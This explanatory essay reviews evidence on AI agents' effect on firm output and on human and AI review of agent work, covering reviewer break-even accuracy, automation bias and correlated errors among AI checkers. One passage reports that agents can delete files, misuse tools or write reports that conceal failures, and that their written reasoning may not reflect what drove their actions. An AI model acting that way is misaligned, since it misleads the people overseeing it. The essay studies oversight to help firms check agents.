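Output per person rose at very different rates across the company between December 2025 and May 2026. Code commits (saved bundles of related changes to a program) per engineer rose 5.1 times. Data queries per scientist and contracts per legal employee rose 3.1 times, deals per salesperson 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter and invoices per accounts-payable employee 1.4 times. Weak links would produce roughly this pattern, since sales calls and job interviews still need people. The pattern could also have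 a simpler explanation, because a company needs only so many recruits and receives only so many invoices, however quickly its staff can process them.

To find out whether agents caused the increase in code, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period. Code output rose sharply after adoption. The comparison helps rule out changes that affected every engineer, such as a busy month before a product launch. However, nobody assigned the agents at random. Engineers may have adopted them when they started projects with a lot of code to write, or the 74 may have had work that suited agents badly. The comparison also covers only the quantity of code, and the study cautions that more code isn't necessarily better.

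Anthropic has also changed whom it hires, with juniors falling from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff. In an April survey reported by NDTV, about one in three machine-learning managers and one in five managers of software engineers said that AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Total technical hiring still grew, so the number of juniors hired fell by less than their share did. If total technical hiring had tripled, for instance, the number of juniors hired would not have changed. Hiring fewer juniors could also reduce the number of experienced reviewers later.

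Anthropic is an unusual company to generalise from. It sells the agents it is measuring, is preparing to offer shares to the public, and tripled in size within a year. The report acknowledges that factors other than AI contributed to the gains and that much of the economy could not copy the company's practices. It is good evidence of how work changed at one firm that uses agents heavily, but it cannot establish how much of the change came from agents or how much more Anthropic would produce with more reviewers.

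### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on review comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

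By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI caused only part of this increase. To estimate how much, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed company-wide trends by using coworkers whose AI use did not change at the same time. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer adopted AI and then continued to grow with use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because different statistical methods put the average increase after adoption between 14 and 42 per cent, and one of these estimates is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

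The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. If the median size is a fair guide, each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many lines of code.

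As the number of pull requests more than tripled, the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The number with such comments still rose about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, about nine times as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

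The effect of this change on waiting times suggests that human review had been delaying work. As the volume of code grew during 2025, the threshold for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours from start to finish. It fell in early 2026 as more changes bypassed human review. For changes that received human comments, the threshold was 63 hours before the growth began, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company therefore sped up mainly by sending less work through human review.

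This means review limits a firm's output only while the firm requires it. Whether a firm benefits from checking less depends on how many errors get through. At this company, the share of changes later reversed did not increase, and developers who used AI to write code were not disproportionately likely to fix bugs afterwards. These measures would miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, so they offer some reassurance about sudden failures but not slower damage.

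He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, since it placed no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Newer technology may explain some of the difference, but the gap suggests that other limits could restrict output before review does in a firm with a lot of old software.

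### From code to finished software

More steps remain between a merged pull request and a product that someone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting service GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

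The combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, was much larger for code than for finished software:

| What the developer produced | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

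Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. In the model, AI work that needs review contributes nothing until it is reviewed. Better AI helps by reducing how much review each piece of work needs.

The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for a lack of human effort at the next stage. A value of zero means it cannot do so at all, and values below one mean that the two are complements. They estimate 0.25. At that value, the gain that passes from one stage to the next is:

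Gain = 1 ÷ ∛(θ ÷ A³ + 1 − θ)

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, and θ is how strongly the next stage's output responds to it. If θ is 0.7, doubling the code multiplies the next stage's output by 1.37. Ten times as much code multiplies it by 1.49, and even an unlimited amount would hardly raise it further. This ceiling is much lower than the 3.3 in the Amdahl example because the formula holds human effort at the next stage fixed. Under Amdahl's law, people can spend the hours they save on production on review.

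The estimate of 0.25 does not confirm that human review causes the bottleneck. It is inferred from how the gains shrink between stages, so anything else that shrinks them would also lower the estimate. The steep fall from 17.3 times as many lines to 3.9 times as many files happens before a developer asks colleagues for a review, although the developer's own checking may contribute to it. The fall may also mean that AI writes more lines to do the same job.

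The last two rows of the table are also imperfect measures of finished work. A developer who makes twice as many improvements to one product has still worked on one project. A release can contain many improvements, so 30 per cent more releases could bring users more than 30 per cent more features. The figures show that a large increase in code does not produce an equally large increase in releases, but they do not measure how much better each release became.

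### Other limits on output

Demand may limit a firm's output even when the firm has plenty of reviewers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also examined the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new applications had risen overall since mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share did not reach even a modest audience. The new applications may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and it is not possible to tell which from the data. Better review might have helped if the applications were poor, but faster review would not have helped if people had no need for more of them.

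Coordination and testing could also limit output. Anthropic's extra meetings suggest that people need time to agree on what agents should do, although the company's growth accounts for some of them. Testing is hard to separate from review in the GitHub figures, because either could cause a fall between pull requests and releases. If slow testing were the main constraint, hiring more reviewers would only move the queue from review to testing.

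The evidence for a review bottleneck is strongest at the company that doubled its output. Waiting times there grew with the volume of code and fell as more of it bypassed human review. But the data are observational, and AI tools were improving during the same months. The GitHub study suggests that there are further limits between merging code and satisfying users, and the Anthropic figures have several possible explanations.

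A firm can learn more about what limits its output by finding where work waits. If finished drafts pile up unread, the firm needs more reviewers or work that is quicker to review. If approved work sits unreleased, it should look at testing and coordination. If customers ignore what it releases, faster review won't help, but reviewers may still be useful for deciding which of the agents' many products are worth releasing.

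## When a human reviewer improves the result

Clearing a backlog of unread drafts helps a firm only if its reviewers improve the drafts overall. Reviewers correct some of an agent's mistakes, but they also change some right answers into wrong ones, and either effect can be larger.

### The break-even point

Let a be the share of outputs that an agent gets right. The reviewer's catch rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that she detects and corrects. Her wrongful override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that she changes into wrong ones. Then:

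Accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)d − af

Suppose an agent writes 100 reports and gets 80 right, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 50 per cent and a wrongful override rate of 5 per cent. She corrects 10 of the 20 wrong reports and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, which leaves 86 right. If a better agent gets 98 right, the same reviewer corrects 1 of the 2 wrong reports and spoils about 5 of the right ones, which leaves about 94. Her review now lowers the number of right reports, because she has fewer wrong ones to correct and more right ones that she might spoil.

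The reviewer raises accuracy only while her corrections outnumber her wrongful overrides, so the agent's accuracy has to be below:

Break-even accuracy = d ÷ (d + f)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 91 per cent. The table compares her with a colleague who also catches half the errors but spoils only 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

| Agent alone | After review, 5% wrongful overrides | After review, 1% wrongful overrides |
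|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The colleague's break-even point is 98 per cent. When an agent is very accurate, leaving its right outputs alone matters more than catching its errors. If the first reviewer corrected every error made by the 98 per cent agent but still spoiled 5 per cent of its right outputs, accuracy would fall from 98 to 95 per cent.

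Some reviewers ignore the agent's answer and do the task afresh. If such a reviewer is right 85 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, she catches 85 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrides 15 per cent of its correct answers. Her break-even point is therefore also 85 per cent, because she replaces the agent's accuracy with her own. To do better than either of them would alone, she has to recognise when the agent is more likely to be right than she is.

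Average accuracy does not reflect how much harm each error does. With the 98 per cent agent, the first reviewer spoils about five reports for every one she corrects. The firm may still want her if the spoiled reports contain a wrong date and the corrected one would have sent a payment to the wrong account. Leaving aside her wages, she is worth having if the errors she removes are, on average, at least five times as harmful as the errors she adds. The formula also leaves out anything a person contributes besides corrections, such as the preferences and context people supplied in the Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI studies.

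### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. A firm that already has a working agent needs the comparison with AI alone to tell whether adding a person helps.

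Whether combining people and AI improved the result depended heavily on which was better at the task. The combination outperformed either one alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, involving people lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, although the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73 per cent) were the same. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was 4 points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was 17 points above the AI alone.

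The formula gives the minimum number of AI verdicts that the participants must have changed. With the hotel reviews, the AI got 73 of every 100 verdicts right, and the participants must have overturned at least 4 of those 73. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 verdicts, a catch rate of at least 63 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

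Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with data up to 26 October 2026. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35, so generative AI has not overturned the earlier result.

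Only 171 of the 1,955 results contribute to that second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular firm.

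Both analyses also set a demanding standard, since they compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. A firm often has to choose before it knows which will do better. Both analyses also pool results from many ways of working with AI, and checking an agent's finished work is only one of them.

The kind of task may matter for agents that write text or code. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose from fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, although the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A person drafting with an AI can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

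### Radiologists and recruiters

A large experiment with radiologists varied both what they knew about the patient and whether they had AI help, so it shows how a reviewer goes wrong in a way that averages across hundreds of experiments do not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Everyone saw the X-ray. Depending on the round, they might also see an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

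The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, although they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Diagnoses improved when the AI's estimates were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy, which means that the radiologists could use information the AI did not have.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same image. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1 because of a faint shadow, and the AI does the same because of the same shadow. If the disease started at even odds and the two judgements were independent, she could correctly multiply them to get 9 to 1. But because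 both rest on the same shadow, the odds are still 3 to 1, and multiplying them would make her much too confident.

In the researchers' model, someone whose only mistake is giving the AI's estimate too little weight still benefits from seeing it, though less than she could. Someone who counts the same evidence twice can end up worse off than if she had never seen the estimate. This matters for agents too, because a reviewer who reads the same documents as the agent and reaches the same conclusion may have confirmed much less than she thinks.

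Radiologists in the experiment diagnosed past cases through a research interface. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) instead examines how radiologists use a deployed system to diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, when their diagnoses affect patients' care. Their agreement with the AI was lopsided and changed over time, and large differences persisted. The study interprets this as active judgement, which is evidence against the idea that people approve whatever a machine suggests. However, the experiment shows that active judgement is not necessarily good judgement.

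In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 formed the main test.

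Recruiters with the 85 per cent accurate AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75 per cent accurate AI. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Their independent judgment helped them improve on the weaker AI's advice, but it also led them to wrongly override the perfect AI.

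Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a recruiter checks an application only when the risk of being wrong outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose she checks only when the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. If the AI leaves her 85 per cent sure, she checks, and in the model a check always finds the right answer. If a better AI leaves her 95 per cent sure, she accepts its advice, and one in twenty of those decisions is wrong. Real checks are less reliable, which would weaken the effect.

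The reviewer formula produces the same reversal if a better AI lowers the reviewers' catch rate enough. Suppose recruiters override 5 per cent of either AI's correct recommendations and catch 60 per cent of the weaker AI's errors. Together with the weaker AI, they are right 86 per cent of the time. With the better AI, their decisions would be worse if they caught less than 37 per cent of its errors. A firm that measures its reviewers on one agent therefore can't assume the same figures will hold when it installs a better one.

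The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment all made the final decisions themselves, so the experiment compares a better AI with a worse one and does not test whether a firm should remove the recruiter. A firm is also unlikely to buy a less accurate agent to keep its staff alert, since it could try other ways of doing so.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can make skilled reviewers catch far fewer errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

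The catch rate is a reviewer's accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong. These radiologists could judge about 80 per cent of cases correctly on their own, but they corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong suggestions. A firm could therefore greatly overestimate its reviewers' catch rate if it bases the estimate on how well they do the job unaided.

This is compatible with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight, because a person can follow some bad advice and reject some good advice. Following bad advice lowers the catch rate, and rejecting good advice raises the wrongful override rate. A reviewer who does both can introduce new errors while leaving average accuracy unchanged.

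Rare errors are also harder to spot. Suppose half of an agent's wrong outputs and 5 per cent of its right ones look odd to a reviewer. If the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, 14 of every 100 outputs look odd to her, and 10 of those are wrong. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, about 6 look odd and only 1 is wrong. She learns that her suspicions are usually mistaken, and she may stop pursuing them. If she does, she will spoil fewer right outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones. Psychologists see a similar pattern in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage, when the targets are rare.

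As the break-even point shows, dismissing most suspicions can be the right policy for average accuracy, but it is a bad one if the firm employs the reviewer to stop the one error in a thousand that would be disastrous.

Reviewers often have too little time as well. In the Claude Code sessions Anthropic studied, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per instruction, and a typical session had about four instructions. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes, not counting time to check it against other sources. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its output also had far more code to read than before.

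People under this pressure look for quicker signs of quality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when an agent cites a real document that doesn't support its claim, or when the tests leave out an important case.

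Agents are also harder to review because their final output may not show what went wrong along the way. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent can delete a file, use a tool incorrectly or write a report that conceals a failure. A reviewer who reads only the report could catch every error in it and still miss the deleted file. The full record of the agent's actions would help, but it is long and technical, and an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its actions.

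Reviewers find it even harder to judge output they could not have produced themselves. The people who spotted fake hotel reviews barely better than chance had no good basis for overruling a more accurate AI. Experts have the same problem when they work slightly outside their field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. But some work is much easier to check than to do. A person who cannot write a program to merge two sets of accounts may still see that the totals disagree.

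### What a reviewer needs to know

The accounts example raises the question of what expertise a reviewer needs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides evidence from about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could rate as an expert if she specified exactly which rules a program had to enforce and noticed the unusual case it got wrong.

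The study counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery added only a little more.

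Expertise also helped when something went wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, experts still reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

Professional background made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other occupations 29 per cent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, although this may be because they were more likely to tell the agent when they were satisfied. This suggests that when a firm chooses someone to oversee an agent that writes financial software, knowledge of finance may matter more than the ability to code.

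The study compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user, but it did not assign people to tasks at random. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the person corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the person. Some of the link between expertise and success may therefore come from how the study measured them. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in how people use it.

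The figures also don't measure how often reviewers catch errors. If an agent wrote code that passed its tests but calculated tax incorrectly, and a novice accepted it, the session could count as a verified success. The study could therefore understate the value of expertise when an error leaves no trace in the transcript, which is when a reviewer matters most.

Experts also give agents more to do. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts may therefore use part of their advantage in judging output to supervise more of it.

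According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, Amazon responded to a series of outages by requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers. An internal briefing had linked the outages to such changes. However, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools. Amazon attributed that incident to an engineer acting on inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, not to faulty AI-written code.

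A senior engineer might have known from memory that that advice was wrong. An engineer who did not know that part of the system would have seen only a change that looked sensible, unless the request for approval also showed where the advice came from.

### Raising the catch rate

A firm can start by sending reviewers fewer outputs. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 950 are right. The reviewer from the first example, who catches 50 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct outputs, would reduce that to about 928 if she reviewed them all. Now suppose the agent can mark 200 outputs as doubtful, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. If she reviews only those, a fifth of the total, she corrects 20 and spoils 8, so 962 outputs are right.

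Selective escalation also gives the reviewer more time for each output, and errors are no longer rare among the outputs she reads, so her catch rate may rise above the 50 per cent in the example. But no one reads the other 800 outputs, so the 10 errors among them reach the customer. The firm could estimate how many errors the sorting misses by checking a random sample of the unmarked outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign X-ray cases, weighing mistakes against the cost of radiologists' time. For most cases, the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and only rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. Showing radiologists the estimate did not save time either. If they had correctly combined it with their own reading, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help, so better training could change this result.

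Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. This suggests that when an agent is unsure, a reviewer should sometimes see the case without the agent's answer. Hiding the answer prevents anchoring, but the firm then pays for someone to do the whole task again. That may be reasonable for an X-ray that takes minutes to read, but not for a program that would take weeks to write.

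Direct evidence for dividing the work between people and AI is limited. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain over the better of people or AI working alone was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, results were significantly better where people and AI handled different parts. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so this result does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

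Attaching evidence to an output could help a reviewer check it, but experiments on explanations in general have had mixed results. In the 2024 analysis, neither an explanation nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. The results are probably mixed because an explanation can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check.

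Evidence is most useful when the reviewer can quickly compare it with the claim. If an agent reports that a contract allows cancellation within 30 days and links to the 80-page contract, the reviewer still has to find the clause, and the link alone may reassure a busy reviewer. If the agent shows the clause beside the claim, the reviewer can read it in seconds. In the Amazon case, showing the relevant wiki passage and the date of its last edit might have exposed the problem, but a reviewer would still have had to look at them.

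Firms can also insert outputs with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. To measure how often reviewers wrongly override correct outputs, firms also have to include outputs they know are right.

Seeded errors can make real ones less surprising to a reviewer. An agent that is right 98 per cent of the time makes about 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the firm adds 80 seeded errors, 100 of the 1,080 outputs are wrong. If a reviewer suspects half of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones, her suspicions are then correct about half the time, up from about one time in six without the seeded errors. She therefore has more reason to pursue each one. However, she has to read 80 extra outputs, and the firm must make sure that none of them reaches a customer.

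The test needs to be fairly large to be useful. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 63 per cent. If she wrongly overrides 10 of 200 outputs known to be right, her true rate of wrongful overrides could be anywhere from 3 to 9 per cent. Even if her catch rate were exactly 50 per cent, the uncertainty in her override rate would put her break-even point anywhere between 85 and 94 per cent, so a firm whose agent is right 90 per cent of the time could not tell whether she was helping.

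Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. A misspelt name or an impossible date is easy to insert and easy to notice, so a test made of such errors would overstate the catch rate. Better test errors are mistakes by the firm's own agents that someone discovered only later, because at least one reviewer has already missed them.

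## Using AI to check AI

Planting errors in the queue lets a firm measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes, but it also gives them more to read. A firm can reduce the reviewers' reading by having an automated checker, usually another AI model, screen everything the agents produce. They then read only what the checker flags and a random sample of what it passes.

### Hours saved and errors missed

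Suppose agents write 1,000 reports a week, 100 of them wrong, and a person takes 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 250 hours a week, the work of about six full-time people. Now suppose an AI checker flags 70 per cent of the wrong reports and 5 per cent of the right ones, and people also read one in twenty of the reports it passes.

| | Right reports | Wrong reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
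| Checker flags, a person reads | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Checker passes, a person reads as part of the sample | 43 | 1.5 | 44 |
| Checker passes, nobody reads | 812 | 28.5 | 841 |

People now read 159 reports a week, which takes 40 hours, so one person can do the work that used to take six. But 28 or 29 wrong reports a week reach customers without anyone having read them.

That person will also miss some of the errors in the reports she reads. If she catches 70 per cent of them, she corrects 50 of the 100 wrong reports, whereas people who read every report equally carefully would correct 70. But she reads only 88 of the 900 right reports, so she has fewer chances to make a right report wrong. If reviewers wrongly override more than about 2.5 per cent of the right reports they read, the firm ends up with fewer wrong reports this way than if people had checked them all.

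One week's random sample is too small to estimate how many errors the checker misses, because about one weekly sample in five would contain no errors. Ten weeks of samples would contain about 15 errors, enough for a rough estimate.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

To let fewer errors through, the firm could add another checker and show people anything that either one flags. If each checker misses 30 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But an error that is hard for one checker to spot may be hard for the other too. For two checkers with the same miss rate, m, the formula is:

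Share of errors both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If ρ is 0.5, the share of errors that both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5 per cent. This is more than twice the 9 per cent the firm would expect if it assumed independence.

| Correlation between misses | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches | Share of all errors both miss |
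|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 19.5% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |

The extra checker also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct reports, independently of the other checker, people have to read another 43 correct reports a week, which takes almost 11 hours.

A firm can estimate the correlation between two checkers' misses by giving both the same seeded errors. With 200 seeded errors and a miss rate of 30 per cent for each checker, about 18 errors should get past both if the misses are independent, and about 39 if the correlation is 0.5. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap between the checker's errors and those of the agent it checks. A checker may do well on a standard test and still accept most of the mistakes that a particular firm's agents make.

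### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The 60 per cent figure leaves out how often both models were wrong on the same question, so it is not a value of ρ.

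An AI checker is likely to approve an agent's wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A firm that estimates its agents' error rate from its checker's verdicts may therefore get too low a figure, which is another reason for people to read the random sample.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured something closer to the correlation in the formula. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that level, two checkers that each miss 30 per cent of errors would both miss about 17 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the pairs, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.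 By a standard statistical formula, the nine judges supplied as much information as 2.2 independent ones. However, the study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, and averaged 0.24 across different models. Choosing a different model therefore reduced the correlation but did not make the errors independent. Using a different kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper, faster type of judge made correlated errors, and that passing work from one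 to the other gained little.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap when it compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. If this means the errors two models share as a proportion of all those either makes, an overlap of 20.6 per cent would imply a correlation between their errors of only 0.06 when each is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but 0.27 when each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks and the other two were more permissive. The overall overlap includes good work wrongly rejected as well as bad work wrongly accepted, so it doesn't show how often two permissive models let the same bad work through.

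In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran a small experiment on pairs of reviews, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

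Giving a checker different evidence may help more than changing the model. If Amazon had given a second model the same outdated wiki that misled its agent, that model could easily have approved the bad advice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a payments case in which one rule counted how many independent sources supported a payment and others counted votes. At the same level of safety, the source-counting rule blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4 per cent.

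### Automated code review

Software companies already use AI checkers on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer, which reads every pull request inside the company and, by October 2025, was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. OpenAI staff change their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. Anthropic runs a similar system on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of these pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the system's findings as incorrect.

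These figures show that the comments are useful, but not how many bugs the reviewers miss. OpenAI chose to accept somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. This tradeoff makes sense when a person also reads the code, but it is riskier if the firm treats a lack of comments as approval.

Anthropic still leaves approval to a person, but some firms do not. Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets an agent approve low-risk changes in a repository that receives more than 400 pull requests a week, though high-risk changes still need a person. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. At 58 per cent, at least 232 pull requests a week need no human reviewer. Vercel first had the agent classify changes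 without acting on them, and spent about three weeks adjusting the agent's instructions until the classifications were accurate enough. It then showed engineers the labels so they could dispute them, before letting the agent approve anything. At Intercom, which sells customer-service software, more than 19 per cent of pull requests go through without a human reviewer, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

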